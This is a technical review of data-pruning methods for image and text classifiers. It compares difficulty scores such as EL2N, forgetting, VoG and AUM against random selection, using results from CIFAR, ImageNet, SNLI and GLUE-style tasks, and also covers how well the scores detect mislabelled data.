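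Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, added imperfect labels to a similar model. They proved that when data is abundant and both the labels and the ranking are excellent, the best way to choose a subset of a given size is to keep hard examples. If the labels are poor but the ranking is excellent, still with abundant data, it is best to keep easy examples, because hard ones are the most likely to have wrong labels. For example, if the labels come from a perceptron whose boundary is tilted 18° from the true one, 10% of them are wrong, and the wrong ones all lie between the two boundaries.

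Even the best subset of a given size can be worse than the whole dataset. Dohmatob and colleagues simulated four cases, combining good or poor labels with a small or large dataset. Keeping all the data gave the lowest error in three of them, and keeping a small, hard subset was best only with good labels and a large dataset.

### Where hard examples do worse than random ones

*Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured how accuracy changes as more of CIFAR-10 is removed. Training on the full dataset gave 95.2%. The last column shows the paper's own method, which also uses forgetting scores but selects images across the whole range of difficulty.

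| Share removed | Random | Hardest by forgetting | Hardest by EL2N | Forgetting with their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94.3 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 95.4 |
| 50% | 93.4 | 95.3 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| 70% | 90.9 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 88.0 | 62.7 | 70.3 | 90.9 |
| 90% | 79.0 | 34.0 | 22.3 | 85.7 |

Keeping the hardest images gives a small gain when up to 50% of the images are removed, but accuracy drops sharply beyond that. The point at which this approach falls behind random selection varies by dataset. On CIFAR-100, selecting images by forgetting score was already worse than random selection with 50% removed (68.6 against 71.1). On SVHN, a house-number dataset, it was still ahead with 70% removed (94.8 against 93.4) but 23 points behind with 90% removed. CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but only a tenth as many per class, so its earlier decline fits the theory that hard examples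 are a bad choice when data are scarce.

When Zheng and colleagues removed 90% of the images from ImageNet, accuracy fell to 13.0% with EL2N, against 52.3% with random selection. Forgetting did as well as random selection, probably because it was partly random itself. After only 90 epochs, many images had the same forgetting count, and the researchers chose among them at random.

In *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, Liu and Han (2026) found an even larger gap when they kept 5% of CIFAR-10. Training on the hardest images by EL2N gave 15.0% accuracy, while the worst of 30 random selections gave 55.5%. They computed EL2N after a single epoch, which partly explains the result, but even with scores from epoch 20, EL2N was 26 to 30 points behind random selection when they kept 5% or 10% of the images.

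Freese and Theunissen also tried removing the hardest images first. With very little data left, this worked better than keeping the hardest, as the theory predicts, but random selection worked better than either. They conclude that a small training set needs a mixture of easy and hard examples. Images that are redundant in a large dataset can become important once most of the similar images are gone.

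An example's difficulty can also change during a single training run. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) found that images a network misclassified at one stage had often been easier for it earlier, because the decision boundary had since moved. A ranking computed only once does not reflect such changes.

### Coverage

Paul and colleagues suspected that heavy pruning by difficulty leaves out whole groups of images. Zheng and colleagues tested this by measuring coverage, meaning how well a selected subset represents all regions of the full dataset. In their definition, a subset covers a share *p* of the data at radius *r* if a share *p* of the data lies within distance *r* of some example in the subset. Averaging the radius needed over all values of *p* gives

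coverage distance = the average distance from an example to the nearest example in the subset.

A lower number means better coverage. They estimated it with test images, measuring distances between the images' features in a trained network. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the model's loss on the full dataset has an upper limit that rises with *r*. The main idea is that a model with zero loss on a kept image should also have a low loss on nearby images if the loss can't change abruptly.

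With half of CIFAR-10 removed, the coverage distance was about the same for selection by forgetting score (0.511) as for random selection (0.509). With 90% removed, it was worse for selection by forgetting score (0.631 against 0.589). Easy images tend to come from crowded regions, where most test images also lie. A few of them can be removed without harm, but removing them all leaves those regions empty.

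Zheng and colleagues' method discards a set share of the hardest images, then divides the remaining range of scores into 50 bands of equal width and draws the same number of images at random from each. If a band has too few images, the method draws the rest of its quota from the other bands.

Suppose there are three bands, with 50 hard images, 400 medium and 2,000 easy, and room for 300 images in total.

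| Method | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest first | 50 | 250 | 0 |
| Random, on average | 6 | 49 | 245 |
| Equal quotas | 50 | 125 | 125 |

Equal quotas keep many more hard images than random selection does, without leaving out the easy ones. With 90% of the data removed, the full method beat random selection by 6.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 on CIFAR-100 using forgetting scores, and by 5.0 on ImageNet using another difficulty score.

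Coverage explains the collapse better than it explains these gains. With 90% of CIFAR-10 removed, the method's coverage distance was 0.592, slightly worse than random selection's 0.589, yet its accuracy was much higher. The mix of difficulties must therefore affect accuracy in some way that average distance does not measure.

At the same pruning rate, equal quotas alone gave 59.4%, removing hard images alone gave 80.6%, and combining the two gave 85.7%. Much of the improvement therefore comes from removing the images that the boundary argument would keep. Removing them may be risky when the data contain many rare kinds of example, such as the hairless sphynx cat. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) cites Feldman's argument that a model may need to memorise such examples to do well on new data.

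The comparison also favours the method somewhat. Zheng and colleagues tried several values for the share of hard images to discard, which takes extra training runs, and used the best one for each dataset and pruning rate, up to 50% on CIFAR-100. Random selection is one of the method's possible settings, so a well-tuned version should rarely do worse than random selection.

### What a fixed score leaves out

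Ayed and Hayou (2023) proved in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* that collecting more data does not solve the problem. A score with a cutoff keeps only one region of the possible examples, so ten times as much data provides ten times as many examples from that region and still none from the rest.

The effect is worst when a score depends on the label and the same input can have different labels. Suppose 90% of annotators would label a blurry photograph "cat" and 10% would label it "dog", and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9. EL2N is about 0.14 for a copy labelled "cat" and 1.27 for one labelled "dog". If the cutoff falls between these values, only the "dog" copies remain, and the retrained model learns the wrong answer. Ayed and Hayou saw this in a simulation when they kept the 20% of examples with the largest gradients. The most common labels in opposite corners of the data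 swapped places.

Ayed and Hayou prove that in two-class problems, pruning by any such score beyond a certain point keeps a large enough neural network's error above the best achievable, however much data there is. Random selection does not have this problem. The theorem does not specify where that point lies, but they place it at 30% of the data or less, based on an earlier benchmark, DeepCore. Liu and Han have since found nine bugs in DeepCore's code, but Zheng and colleagues' results show a similar collapse in performance.

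The result doesn't contradict Sorscher and colleagues' theory, because that theory is about a perceptron, which has only one straight boundary. The classifier that uses weight can likewise be trained without any of the 40 kg dogs, since it labels everything above the cutoff a dog. A large network isn't restricted to a single cutoff, so it may predict anything for heavy animals if it never trains on one.

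Ayed and Hayou solve this by filling part of the subset with random examples from those the score would discard, and giving them more weight in training. If an engineer keeps 20% of the data and chooses a tenth of that at random, each random example counts 41 times as much as one chosen by score. The method removes the permanent gap, but they say it does not always beat random selection.

### The cost of choosing

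These comparisons ignore the compute needed to calculate the scores. Liu and Han included it in a benchmark of 11 selection methods on four image datasets, with 1,674 training runs. They set eight compute budgets on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny ImageNet, and let each method use its best combination of subset size and training length. At all 16 budgets, the winner was one of three simple strategies: random selection with equal numbers per class, a new random subset every epoch, or training on all the data for fewer epochs.

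On ImageNet, with about 18 GPU-hours, training on the full dataset for fewer epochs reached 66.2% accuracy. Class-balanced random selection reached 65.8%, and Herding, which picks images whose average features match the average for their class, reached 64.1%. Selecting images with Herding took 5.45 hours before training began.

When Liu and Han ignored selection costs, the forgetting method often ranked first for subsets with at least half the data, but the choice of method made little difference at that size. Their benchmark did not include Zheng and colleagues' method. Selection costs matter less to someone who will reuse the subset for many models or already has the scores from an earlier training run.

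### What to expect from text

If text behaves like images, difficulty scores should help most when an engineer removes up to about half of a large, clean classification dataset. Even then, the improvement over random selection may be only a point or two. With heavier pruning, keeping only the hardest texts should be worse than choosing at random. Less pruning should be enough to cause this when there are few examples per label or many wrong labels.

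Sorscher and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image model on 10% of CIFAR-10, chosen by EL2N, and matched or exceeded the accuracy they got by fine-tuning it on the full dataset. A pretrained model has already learned a great deal about images, so even a small fine-tuning set may act like plentiful data. Pretrained text classifiers might therefore tolerate more pruning than networks trained from scratch. But random subsets should also work better for them, so a score would have less room to improve on random selection.

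There is less reason to expect difficult examples to help generative models, which have no single label per example. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) fine-tuned such models and found that selecting examples by difficulty score often worked no better than selecting them at random.

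## Pruning data for pretrained text classifiers

Unlike scores based on probabilities, VoG has to be adapted for text because it uses gradients with respect to the input. Words have no numeric value that can be increased slightly, as a pixel's brightness can.

### From pixels to embeddings

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. To compute VoG for each example, Anand and colleagues took the gradient of the labelled class's logit with respect to every number in every token's embedding, at each of ten checkpoints. Their embeddings have 512 numbers, so a text of 20 tokens has 10,240 gradients, while a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 after averaging over colours. They then measured how much each gradient varied across the checkpoints and averaged the results over the text. *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet* (2024) uses the same approach,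 and Pandia and colleagues extended it to generative models.

The formula that Anand and colleagues print for the variation of one gradient *G* over *N* checkpoints, with mean μ, is

*V* = (1/√*N*) × (*G* − μ)².

The text formula omits the sum over checkpoints, presumably by mistake, since their pseudocode takes the ordinary variance. It also has no square root over the squared deviation, whereas the image formula does as Seedat and colleagues write it. In the paper by Agarwal and colleagues, the root appears to cover only the factor 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of checkpoints. If so, the image and text formulas are the same.

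The factor 1/√*N* is the same for every example, so normalisation removes it. But averaging variances can give a different ranking from averaging standard deviations, as the 2020 and 2022 versions of VoG can for pictures. Within a class, averaging variances ranks texts as the 2020 version would, because taking a root after averaging doesn't change the order. Averaging variances also gives more weight to a single very unstable word than averaging standard deviations does.

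Embeddings also add two complications that pixels don't. Fine-tuning can change the embeddings, so the gradients at two checkpoints may refer to slightly different inputs. Texts also vary in length, and software usually pads the shorter ones in a batch with blank tokens. These tokens don't affect the model's output, so their gradients stay at zero, and including them in the average would make short texts look easier. The published pseudocode has no step to exclude them.

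### Fine-tuning learns most examples quickly

Pretraining lets a text model fit most examples within an epoch or two of fine-tuning. After six epochs on SNLI, Anand and colleagues' model classified close to 97% of the training pairs correctly. Many pairs then had EL2N scores near zero, which makes them very hard to rank.

By about epoch 7, the EL2N scores of the easiest half of the data had a standard deviation of around 0.0001, while the score of a single pair varied by about 0.01 between training runs. Averaging ten runs reduces this noise to about 0.003, which is still 30 times the spread between pairs. Reducing it to 0.0001 would take about 10,000 runs. An engineer removing the easiest third of the data at this stage would in effect be choosing at random from the easy half.

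Forgetting scores have a similar problem. When Anand and colleagues checked the training set every 500 steps instead of every 50, the number of pairs with no forgetting events rose by about 26%.

VoG may be less affected by this. EL2N and the loss gradient both approach zero as the probability of the correct label approaches 1, but the gradient of a logit doesn't have to. Two pairs whose correct labels both have probability 0.999 can still have very different logit gradients, and these can keep changing from checkpoint to checkpoint. This could be why VoG needed no tuning in the SNLI experiments.

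### Five scores on SNLI

Each SNLI example has a premise, which describes a scene, and a hypothesis. The model must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or is neutral, meaning it could be true or false. SNLI has about 550,000 training pairs.

Anand and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-small, a pretrained text model with four layers and 29.1 million parameters, for ten epochs. They ranked the training pairs by each of five scores, removed easy, hard or random pairs, and retrained the model three times for each setting. For most scores, removing the hardest pairs lowered accuracy more than removing the easiest, as it does with images when data are plentiful.

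Accuracy was 85.52% with all the data and 85.04% after class-normalised VoG was used to remove the easiest 45%, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points over the three runs. Dataset-normalised VoG gave 84.60%, with a standard deviation of 1.50 points. The table compares each score with random pruning and shows what these results required.

| Score | Training runs used for scoring | What they had to tune | Compared with random pruning |
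|---|---|---|---|
| VoG | 1 | Nothing | About equal up to 10% removed, then better |
| Forgetting | 3 | How often to check the data | Consistently better (84.58% accuracy with 45% removed) |
| TracIn self-influence | 1 | Which layer's gradients to use | Better up to about 30% removed |
| EL2N | 10 | The epoch at which to compute it | Better up to about 25% removed, then worse |
| PVI | 10 for each of two models | How long to train | Generally no better beyond 5% to 10% removed |

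Anand and colleagues plot the accuracy of random pruning but don't state the figures, though another result puts an upper limit on it. Forgetting beat random pruning and reached 84.58% with 45% of the data removed, so random pruning was below 84.58% and VoG's lead over it was more than 0.46 points. Removing 45% of the data lowered accuracy by 0.48 points with VoG and by more than 0.94 points with random pruning.

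The comparison did not unfairly favor VoG. Anand and colleagues tried several versions of the other scores and kept those that worked best for pruning. Most of those scores also used several training runs, which reduces noise. VoG used one run and no tuning, and it still did best.

Some of this tuning takes a lot of compute. To get usable forgetting scores, Anand and colleagues checked all 550,000 pairs every 50 steps for two epochs. At their batch size of 128, that is about 170 extra passes through the data for each of three runs, while an ordinary training run makes ten passes. They describe this as hard to apply in a production system. TracIn required choosing a layer, because calculating gradients for all the parameters takes too much compute. Gradients from the last hidden layer of the encoder, the part of the model that processes the text, gave better and more stable results than gradients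 from the final classifier weights.

VoG also requires extra compute, since calculating gradients at ten checkpoints takes roughly as much as ten epochs of training. Even if the checkpoints already exist, it would take three later training runs for removing 45% of the data to save compute overall.

### What the scores selected

Slightly more than half of the hardest 5% of pairs by EL2N were also among the hardest 5% by TracIn; the overlap would be only 5% if the scores were unrelated. One would expect this much overlap if both scores mainly measure the size of the model's error.

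Anand and colleagues suggest that removing such pairs does damage because they define the boundaries between classes. As evidence, they used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data as a flat map. Most of the hardest 5% by EL2N lay between the entailment and neutral clusters (entailment is the label for hypotheses that follow from the premise). After they removed these pairs and retrained, the clusters became less distinct. But the boundary that almost disappeared was between contradiction and neutral, not where most of the removed pairs lay. Distances on t-SNE maps are also unreliable, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

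The extremes of the VoG rankings include some pairs whose scores don't measure difficulty. The ten hardest pairs listed for class-normalised VoG all score 10,000 and have a dash in place of a label, which SNLI uses when annotators did not reach a majority. The ten easiest pairs under dataset normalisation also have dashes, and one pair, about a girl with a pinwheel on someone's shoulders, is in both lists. This is probably because an unlabelled pair has no correct logit, so all its gradients are zero. It therefore gets the lowest possible raw score, which puts it at the easy end of the whole dataset. But if the software treats unlabelled pairs as a separate class, normalising within that class means dividing zero by zero, which may produce an arbitrary large number. Unlabelled pairs are rare in SNLI, so they probably had little effect on accuracy, but someone who inspected only the top of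 the class-normalised list would have seen only unlabelled pairs.

### Scores computed too early

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues had tested EL2N and GraNd on text a year earlier, in *BERT on a Data Diet* (2022). They fine-tuned BERT-base (110 million parameters) on MultiNLI and on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. They averaged the scores over five runs and kept the hardest examples.

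For images, Paul and colleagues found that scores from early in training worked well. On text, the earliest scores could do worse than random selection, because the selected examples had a very uneven mix of labels. The classifier layer on top of a pretrained model starts with random weights, so at first it may favour one label for almost every text. Suppose it gives every sentence pair probabilities of 0.5 for entailment, 0.3 for neutral and 0.2 for contradiction. EL2N is then 0.62 for all entailment pairs, 0.88 for neutral pairs and 0.99 for contradiction pairs. If the three labels are equally common, keeping the hardest 70% of the data keeps every neutral and contradiction pair but only a tenth of the entailment pairs.

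Scores for AG News were acceptable after about 500 steps. MultiNLI took longer, and Fayyaz and colleagues recommend training for at least one full epoch, which is 12,272 steps on that dataset. Anand and colleagues got their best EL2N results at about epoch 2, and by epoch 7 the scores had become too compressed. The useful period may therefore last only a few epochs, and an engineer can't find it by copying a setting from image training.

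Fayyaz and colleagues also pruned the data using scores from the end of the first epoch. On AG News, the hardest examples beat a random selection even when the researchers kept only a small part of the data. On MultiNLI, the hardest examples did worse than a random selection until the researchers kept about 60% of the data. Both scores beat random selection on both datasets when the researchers kept at least 70%.

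Leaving out the very hardest examples helped. Fayyaz and colleagues selected the hardest 70% of MultiNLI, then removed the hardest few per cent. A model trained on the remaining 66% of the dataset was more accurate than one trained on all of it. On AG News, training on 67% of the data gave about the same accuracy as training on all of it. Some of the removed examples have obvious label errors. In one MultiNLI pair, the premise says someone was very fortunate and the hypothesis says they were very unfortunate, but the label is entailment.

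Fayyaz and colleagues also argue that a single run gives nearly the same EL2N ranking as five, because one run's scores correlated at 0.93 with the five-run average. That average includes the run itself, which inflates the correlation. The result implies that two separate runs would correlate at about 0.83, so many individual examples would still change rank between runs.

### The most influential examples make a poor training set

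Kocijan and Bowman (2020) wanted to train on SNLI and do well on MultiNLI, which has the same three labels but more varied sentences. They used influence functions to estimate directly how each SNLI pair affected the loss on MultiNLI's validation set, because difficulty scores contain no information about a particular target. They ranked the pairs by this estimate, fine-tuned RoBERTa on different parts of the ranking, and measured accuracy on the same validation set.

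The best-ranked and worst-ranked pairs both made much poorer training sets than random pairs. If the estimates were a good guide to usefulness, the best-ranked pairs should have made a better one. Subsets from the middle of the ranking did about as well as random ones or slightly better, and no subset beat the full dataset. The result was similar when Kocijan and Bowman kept only the pairs with positive estimated influence, about 40% of the data. Searching for better training settings helped little or not at all.

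The gap was too large to be due to chance, so the estimates contained some information about the pairs. Kocijan and Bowman could not explain it. They note that influence functions become more fragile as networks grow and that a lower loss doesn't always mean higher accuracy, but they argue these problems would produce noise rather than such a large drop.

One possible explanation is that difficult pairs, which have large gradients, fill both ends of the ranking and leave the easier pairs in the middle. Training only on difficult pairs would then fail for the same reason it fails with images. However, Kocijan and Bowman looked through the selected pairs and saw no obvious pattern.

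The method also adds up estimates for single examples, and the sum may be a poor estimate of the effect of removing 60% of the training data. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against using influence functions to choose large subsets than against using them to find the few pairs behind a particular prediction.

### What one dataset can show

SNLI is an unusually convenient dataset for pruning. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that a model trained on the hypotheses without the premises reached 57.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Annotators wrote each hypothesis to fit a required label, and their word choice often reveals that label.

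The easiest pairs by class-normalised VoG look like examples of this. All ten that Anand and colleagues list are contradictions, and in five of them the hypothesis describes a person or animal asleep or in bed, while the premise describes another situation, such as riding a bicycle or standing in the snow. A model needs only a limited number of these pairs to learn that "sleeping" suggests a contradiction, and the same shortcut works on SNLI's own test set. The easy half of a dataset with fewer shortcuts might be less redundant. Anand and colleagues did not test their pruned models on sentence pairs from another source, where these shortcuts might not help.

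They also repeated the VoG experiment with BERT-base, which has nearly four times as many parameters as BERT-small. With the easiest 45% of examples removed, accuracy was 86.70%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points across three runs. Compared with BERT-small, accuracy rose by a similar amount for VoG and random pruning. This suggests that VoG pruning doesn't fail on a somewhat larger BERT model, but with this much variation between runs, a half-point advantage over random pruning would be hard to detect.

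The clean SNLI results therefore show that VoG can work on text, but not that it usually does. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that SNLI may not be representative, and also tested VoG on SNLI with added label noise and on voice-assistant data.

### Later tests on more tasks

Tayaranian, Mozafari and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Pruning of Fine-tuning Datasets for Transformer-based Language Models*, tested larger models on five tasks. The models were RoBERTa-large and OPT-350M, a generative model with an added classifier layer. They fine-tuned each model six times, usually for three epochs, and gave each example an H-score:

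H-score = the number of runs in which the model classified the example correctly at every epoch.

An example with a score of 6 is easy, and one with a score of 0 was misclassified at least once in every run. Tayaranian and colleagues removed both groups and trained on the rest. They compared this with training on random subsets of the same size, and on subsets of the examples with the highest variability, which Swayamdipta and colleagues call "ambiguous". The table shows accuracy on four of the tasks. In SST-2, the model classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and in RACE, it answers multiple-choice questions about articles.

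| Task and model | Share kept | H-score 1 to 5 | Highest variability | Random | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, RoBERTa-large | 21% | 92.50 | 91.33 | 91.55 | 92.25 |
| SNLI, OPT-350M | 26% | 90.07 | 85.54 | 87.97 | 89.75 |
| MultiNLI, RoBERTa-large | 27% | 90.57 | 89.55 | 89.72 | 90.04 |
| MultiNLI, OPT-350M | 35% | 83.53 | 55.26 | 81.74 | 83.98 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa-large | 24% | 95.80 | 95.76 | 95.26 | 95.79 |
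| RACE, RoBERTa-large | 62% | 82.95 | 43.21 | 82.44 | 84.67 |

Removing 79% of SNLI at random lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy by only 0.70 points, so keeping full accuracy after heavy pruning of SNLI is less impressive than it sounds. On such a model, a good score can improve on random pruning by only a point or so. The H-score had more room to improve with the weaker OPT-350M, where it beat random pruning by about 2 points on SNLI and MultiNLI. Computing the H-score takes six fine-tuning runs on the full dataset, which makes sense only if someone will reuse the subset many times.

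The high-variability subsets were unreliable. On MultiNLI, RoBERTa-large's accuracy dropped from 89.55% with the most variable 27% of the data to 77.30% with 21% and 37.56% with 17%. Swayamdipta and colleagues had found that training on the most ambiguous third of SNLI and MultiNLI matched or nearly matched training on the full data. The two results may be compatible, because most of Tayaranian and colleagues' subsets were smaller than a third, and they computed variability over six short runs instead of one longer one. High variability still worked well on SQuAD v2, where the model picks out the answer to a question in a passage. With 47% of the data, it beat both the H-score and the full dataset.

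Some of the accuracies are far below chance. OPT-350M reached only 17% on SNLI when trained on the most variable 5% of the pairs, although choosing labels at random would give 33%. The model must therefore have learned something systematically wrong, as in Ayed and Hayou's simulation. Adding hard examples to a training set that otherwise works can also lower accuracy. On MultiNLI, OPT-350M reached 81% when trained on pairs with H-scores from 1 to 4, but adding the pairs with a score of 0 lowered accuracy to 43%.

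In *Swift Cross-Dataset Pruning*, Nguyen and He (2025) tested EL2N and forgetting on six tasks with DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. In RTE, the model judges whether one text follows from another, and in QNLI, whether a text answers a question. In MRPC, it judges whether two sentences mean the same, and in CoLA, whether a sentence is grammatical. In SWAG, it chooses the most likely continuation of a scene. Each cell lists the three-run averages for random selection, EL2N and forgetting, in that order. CoLA's figures are correlations multiplied by 100, so zero means no better than guessing. The other figures are accuracies.

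| Task | Training examples | 10% removed | 50% removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,490 | 58.1 / 53.7 / 56.0 | 53.9 / 45.8 / 47.5 | 54.8 / 44.0 / 45.1 |
| MRPC | 3,670 | 82.4 / 84.2 / 84.8 | 81.2 / 68.5 / 74.6 | 75.0 / 68.4 / 70.1 |
| CoLA | 8,550 | 47.3 / 51.5 / 49.7 | 43.6 / 12.9 / 43.9 | 36.1 / 0.0 / 4.1 |
| SST-2 | 67,300 | 90.3 / 90.7 / 90.4 | 89.8 / 90.5 / 90.8 | 89.5 / 88.8 / 89.9 |
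| SWAG | 73,500 | 65.2 / 67.2 / 67.2 | 64.0 / 55.8 / 61.4 | 62.9 / 28.1 / 53.2 |
| QNLI | 105,000 | 87.4 / 89.1 / 89.2 | 86.1 / 83.9 / 86.5 | 85.3 / 66.5 / 75.9 |

The pattern is the same as with images, but accuracy collapses after less pruning. With 10% of the training data removed, both EL2N and forgetting scores beat random selection on every task except RTE, the smallest. With 70% removed, EL2N was worse than random on all six tasks and forgetting on five. On SWAG, which has four options per question, accuracy with EL2N was close to chance even though more than 20,000 training examples remained. EL2N was also well below random selection on RTE with BERT, ALBERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, so the failure isn't specific to DistilBERT.

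The gains at 10% pruning may be partly due to a weak random baseline. On SWAG, increasing the share of data removed at random from 10% to 30% lowered the result by less than half a point, so removing the first 10% should have little effect too. Yet at 10%, random selection did 2 points worse than either score. On CoLA, removing the first 10% at random lowered the result from 51.8 to 47.3, a larger drop than from removing the next 40%.

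Nguyen and He also tried Zheng and colleagues' method, which samples from the whole range of difficulty and had worked well on heavily pruned image datasets. With 70% of the data removed, it did far better on most tasks than keeping the hardest texts, but it beat random selection on only two of the six, by less than a point each time. It may not have done better against random selection because Zheng and colleagues had tuned it for each image dataset.

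Nguyen and He's own method doesn't require a training run. It represents each text by its word frequencies, giving rare words more weight, and measures how far the text lies from the centre of the dataset. For all but the smallest subsets, it then draws texts from every distance band. This takes seconds, while scores that require a training run typically take about an hour on a dataset like SWAG. With 70% of the data removed, the method beat random selection on all six tasks, though by less than a point on four. Neither Nguyen and He nor Tayaranian and colleagues tested VoG, so their results don't show whether VoG's lead at high pruning rates extends beyond SNLI.

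## Whether the scores find mislabelled examples

Mislabelled examples should be hard to learn, so they should collect at the difficult end of a ranking. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, explain why with a picture of a bird labelled "dog". The picture's own gradient pushes the network towards "dog", but for most of training the gradients of the other bird pictures push it more strongly towards "bird".

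A correctly labelled example can score as high as a mislabelled one if it is unusual, like the only hairless cat in a dataset. Scores computed late in training may also rank mislabelled examples as easy, because the model's loss on them is low once it has memorised their labels.

### VoG with shuffled labels

Agarwal and colleagues shuffled 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained a network on each dataset until it made no training errors, so it had memorised the wrong labels, and computed VoG from checkpoints across training. They compared the scores of the shuffled and unshuffled images with a t-test, which assesses whether two groups' averages differ. The difference was significant at *p* < 0.001 on both datasets.

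This is weak evidence that VoG can find errors, because a *p*-value depends on the number of images as well as the size of the difference. With 10,000 shuffled images and 40,000 others, a difference of 0.04 standard deviations is enough for *p* < 0.001. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a shuffled image would then outrank an unshuffled one only 51% of the time. The real separation may be much larger, but measuring it would require counting the shuffled images near the top of the ranking.

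### Wrong labels in SNLI

Anand and colleagues shuffled between 5% and 30% of the labels in SNLI, then pruned the data using VoG, TracIn self-influence or PVI. Because SNLI has three labels, about a third of the shuffled pairs kept their original label, so the dataset with "30%" noise had 110,189 wrong labels, or 20% of the total.

At every noise level, removing the pairs with the lowest variance-of-gradients (VoG) scores beat random pruning when a large share of the data was removed. In some cases it recovered part of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. Removing the pairs with the highest VoG scores did worse than random pruning, which would be surprising if the wrong labels were concentrated there. With TracIn and PVI, removing the hardest 5% to 10% of pairs gave a small but consistent gain.

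To find out whether these gains came from removing errors, Anand and colleagues compared the pruned pairs with the mislabelled ones in the noisiest dataset. They used the Jaccard index:

overlap = number of pairs in both sets / number of pairs in at least one set.

The researchers found an overlap of 0.11 for the easiest pairs by VoG, 0.11 for the hardest by TracIn and 0.09 for the hardest by PVI. They report 0.11 for random pairs and conclude that the gains did not come from removing errors.

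The chance level depends on the sizes of the two sets. If 20% of the labels are wrong and an engineer removes a random 20% of the pairs, 4% of the pairs are in both sets and 36% are in at least one, so the chance level is 0.04/0.36 = 0.11. Anand and colleagues do not state how many pairs they removed for this comparison. They also give 0.11 as the chance level for two sets of 5% in their clean-data experiment, but it should be about 0.03. The table shows what the reported overlaps would mean for different amounts of pruning.

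| Share of data removed | Overlap by chance | Wrong labels among removed pairs, if overlap is 0.11 | Wrong labels among removed pairs, if overlap is 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.04 | 50% | 41% |
| 10% | 0.07 | 30% | 25% |
| 20% | 0.11 | 20% | 17% |

If the TracIn figure refers to the hardest 5%, half of those pairs were mislabelled, and removing them could easily explain the gain in accuracy. If it refers to the hardest 20%, TracIn did no better than chance at finding errors. The conclusion is safer for VoG, whose gains came from removing large shares of the data. For shares that large, the chance level is 0.11 or higher, so pruning the easiest pairs by VoG probably removed no more errors than random pruning would.

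The PVI result is also puzzling because only 6% of the mislabelled pairs had a negative PVI, meaning that the model was less confident in the wrong label with the text than without it. Anand and colleagues computed PVI on pairs the model had trained on, so it may have memorised the other wrong labels, which would raise their PVI. But they trained it for only two epochs, which seems too few for a small model to memorise 100,000 wrong labels.

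### How accuracy can rise while the errors stay

A wrong label does the most harm where few correct examples contradict it. In a large group of similar pairs from the noisiest SNLI dataset, about 80% of the labels would be correct and 10% would be each of the two wrong ones, so the model could still learn the right answer. Removing some of these pairs does little harm, whether their labels are right or wrong, and allows the pruned dataset to keep more pairs from regions where the data are sparse. This is probably how VoG beat random pruning.

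Pruning also shortens training. If the number of epochs stays the same, removing 45% of the pairs removes 45% of the updates, so the model has less time to memorise errors. This could help explain why accuracy was sometimes higher with pruning than without it, but not why VoG did better than random pruning, which shortens training just as much.

### The area under the margin

Pleiss and colleagues designed a score to separate wrong labels from difficult but correct ones. The area under the margin (AUM) is the margin between the given label's logit and the highest other logit, averaged over *T* epochs:

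AUM = (1/*T*) × the sum over epochs of the margin.

A low AUM suggests a wrong label. Even when two pictures have the same loss, the margin can distinguish one that is merely unclear from one for which the network strongly favours another class. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.3 for two pictures labelled "dog". For the first, the next most likely class gets 0.2. For the second, "bird" gets 0.65. The loss is 1.20 for both, but the margin is 0.41 for the first and −0.77 for the second.

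Averaging over epochs reduces the effect of memorisation. The mislabelled film review that the model memorised in the last of five epochs has margins of −2.9, −2.9, −2.2, −1.7 and 2.2. These average to an AUM of −1.5, well below the ambiguous review's 0.3. Pleiss and colleagues also stop training before the first cut in the learning rate, usually about halfway through, when the network has memorised fewer errors.

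A ranking does not show where the errors end, so Pleiss and colleagues set a cutoff by assigning some training images to a made-up extra class. The network can learn these labels only by memorising them, so the relabelled images behave like mislabelled ones. Any other image counts as mislabelled if its AUM is below the 99th percentile of the relabelled images' AUMs. A second run uses a different set of relabelled images so that the first set can be checked too. Each run is half the usual length, so the two together take about as much compute as one ordinary run.

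The table shows test error after retraining without the flagged images. In the last two rows, every wrong label is the next class in a fixed order, so a mislabelled bird, for example, is always labelled a dog.

| Dataset and wrong labels | All images | After removal by AUM | Correctly labelled images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% random | 25.0 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% random | 43.3 | 12.5 | 9.7 |
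| CIFAR-100, 20% random | 50.4 | 34.5 | 35.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% random | 62.5 | 38.7 | 39.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% next class | 43.7 | 41.3 | 10.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% next class | 61.8 | 59.8 | 38.8 |

When the planted label errors were random, pruning with AUM recovered most of the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it did slightly better than removing exactly the planted errors. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that AUM also removed images that were ambiguous or mislabelled in the original dataset. This would explain why using AUM to remove 13% of the ordinary CIFAR-100 training set lowered the error from 33.0% to 31.8%. Accuracy after pruning is therefore an unreliable measure of how many planted errors a score has found.

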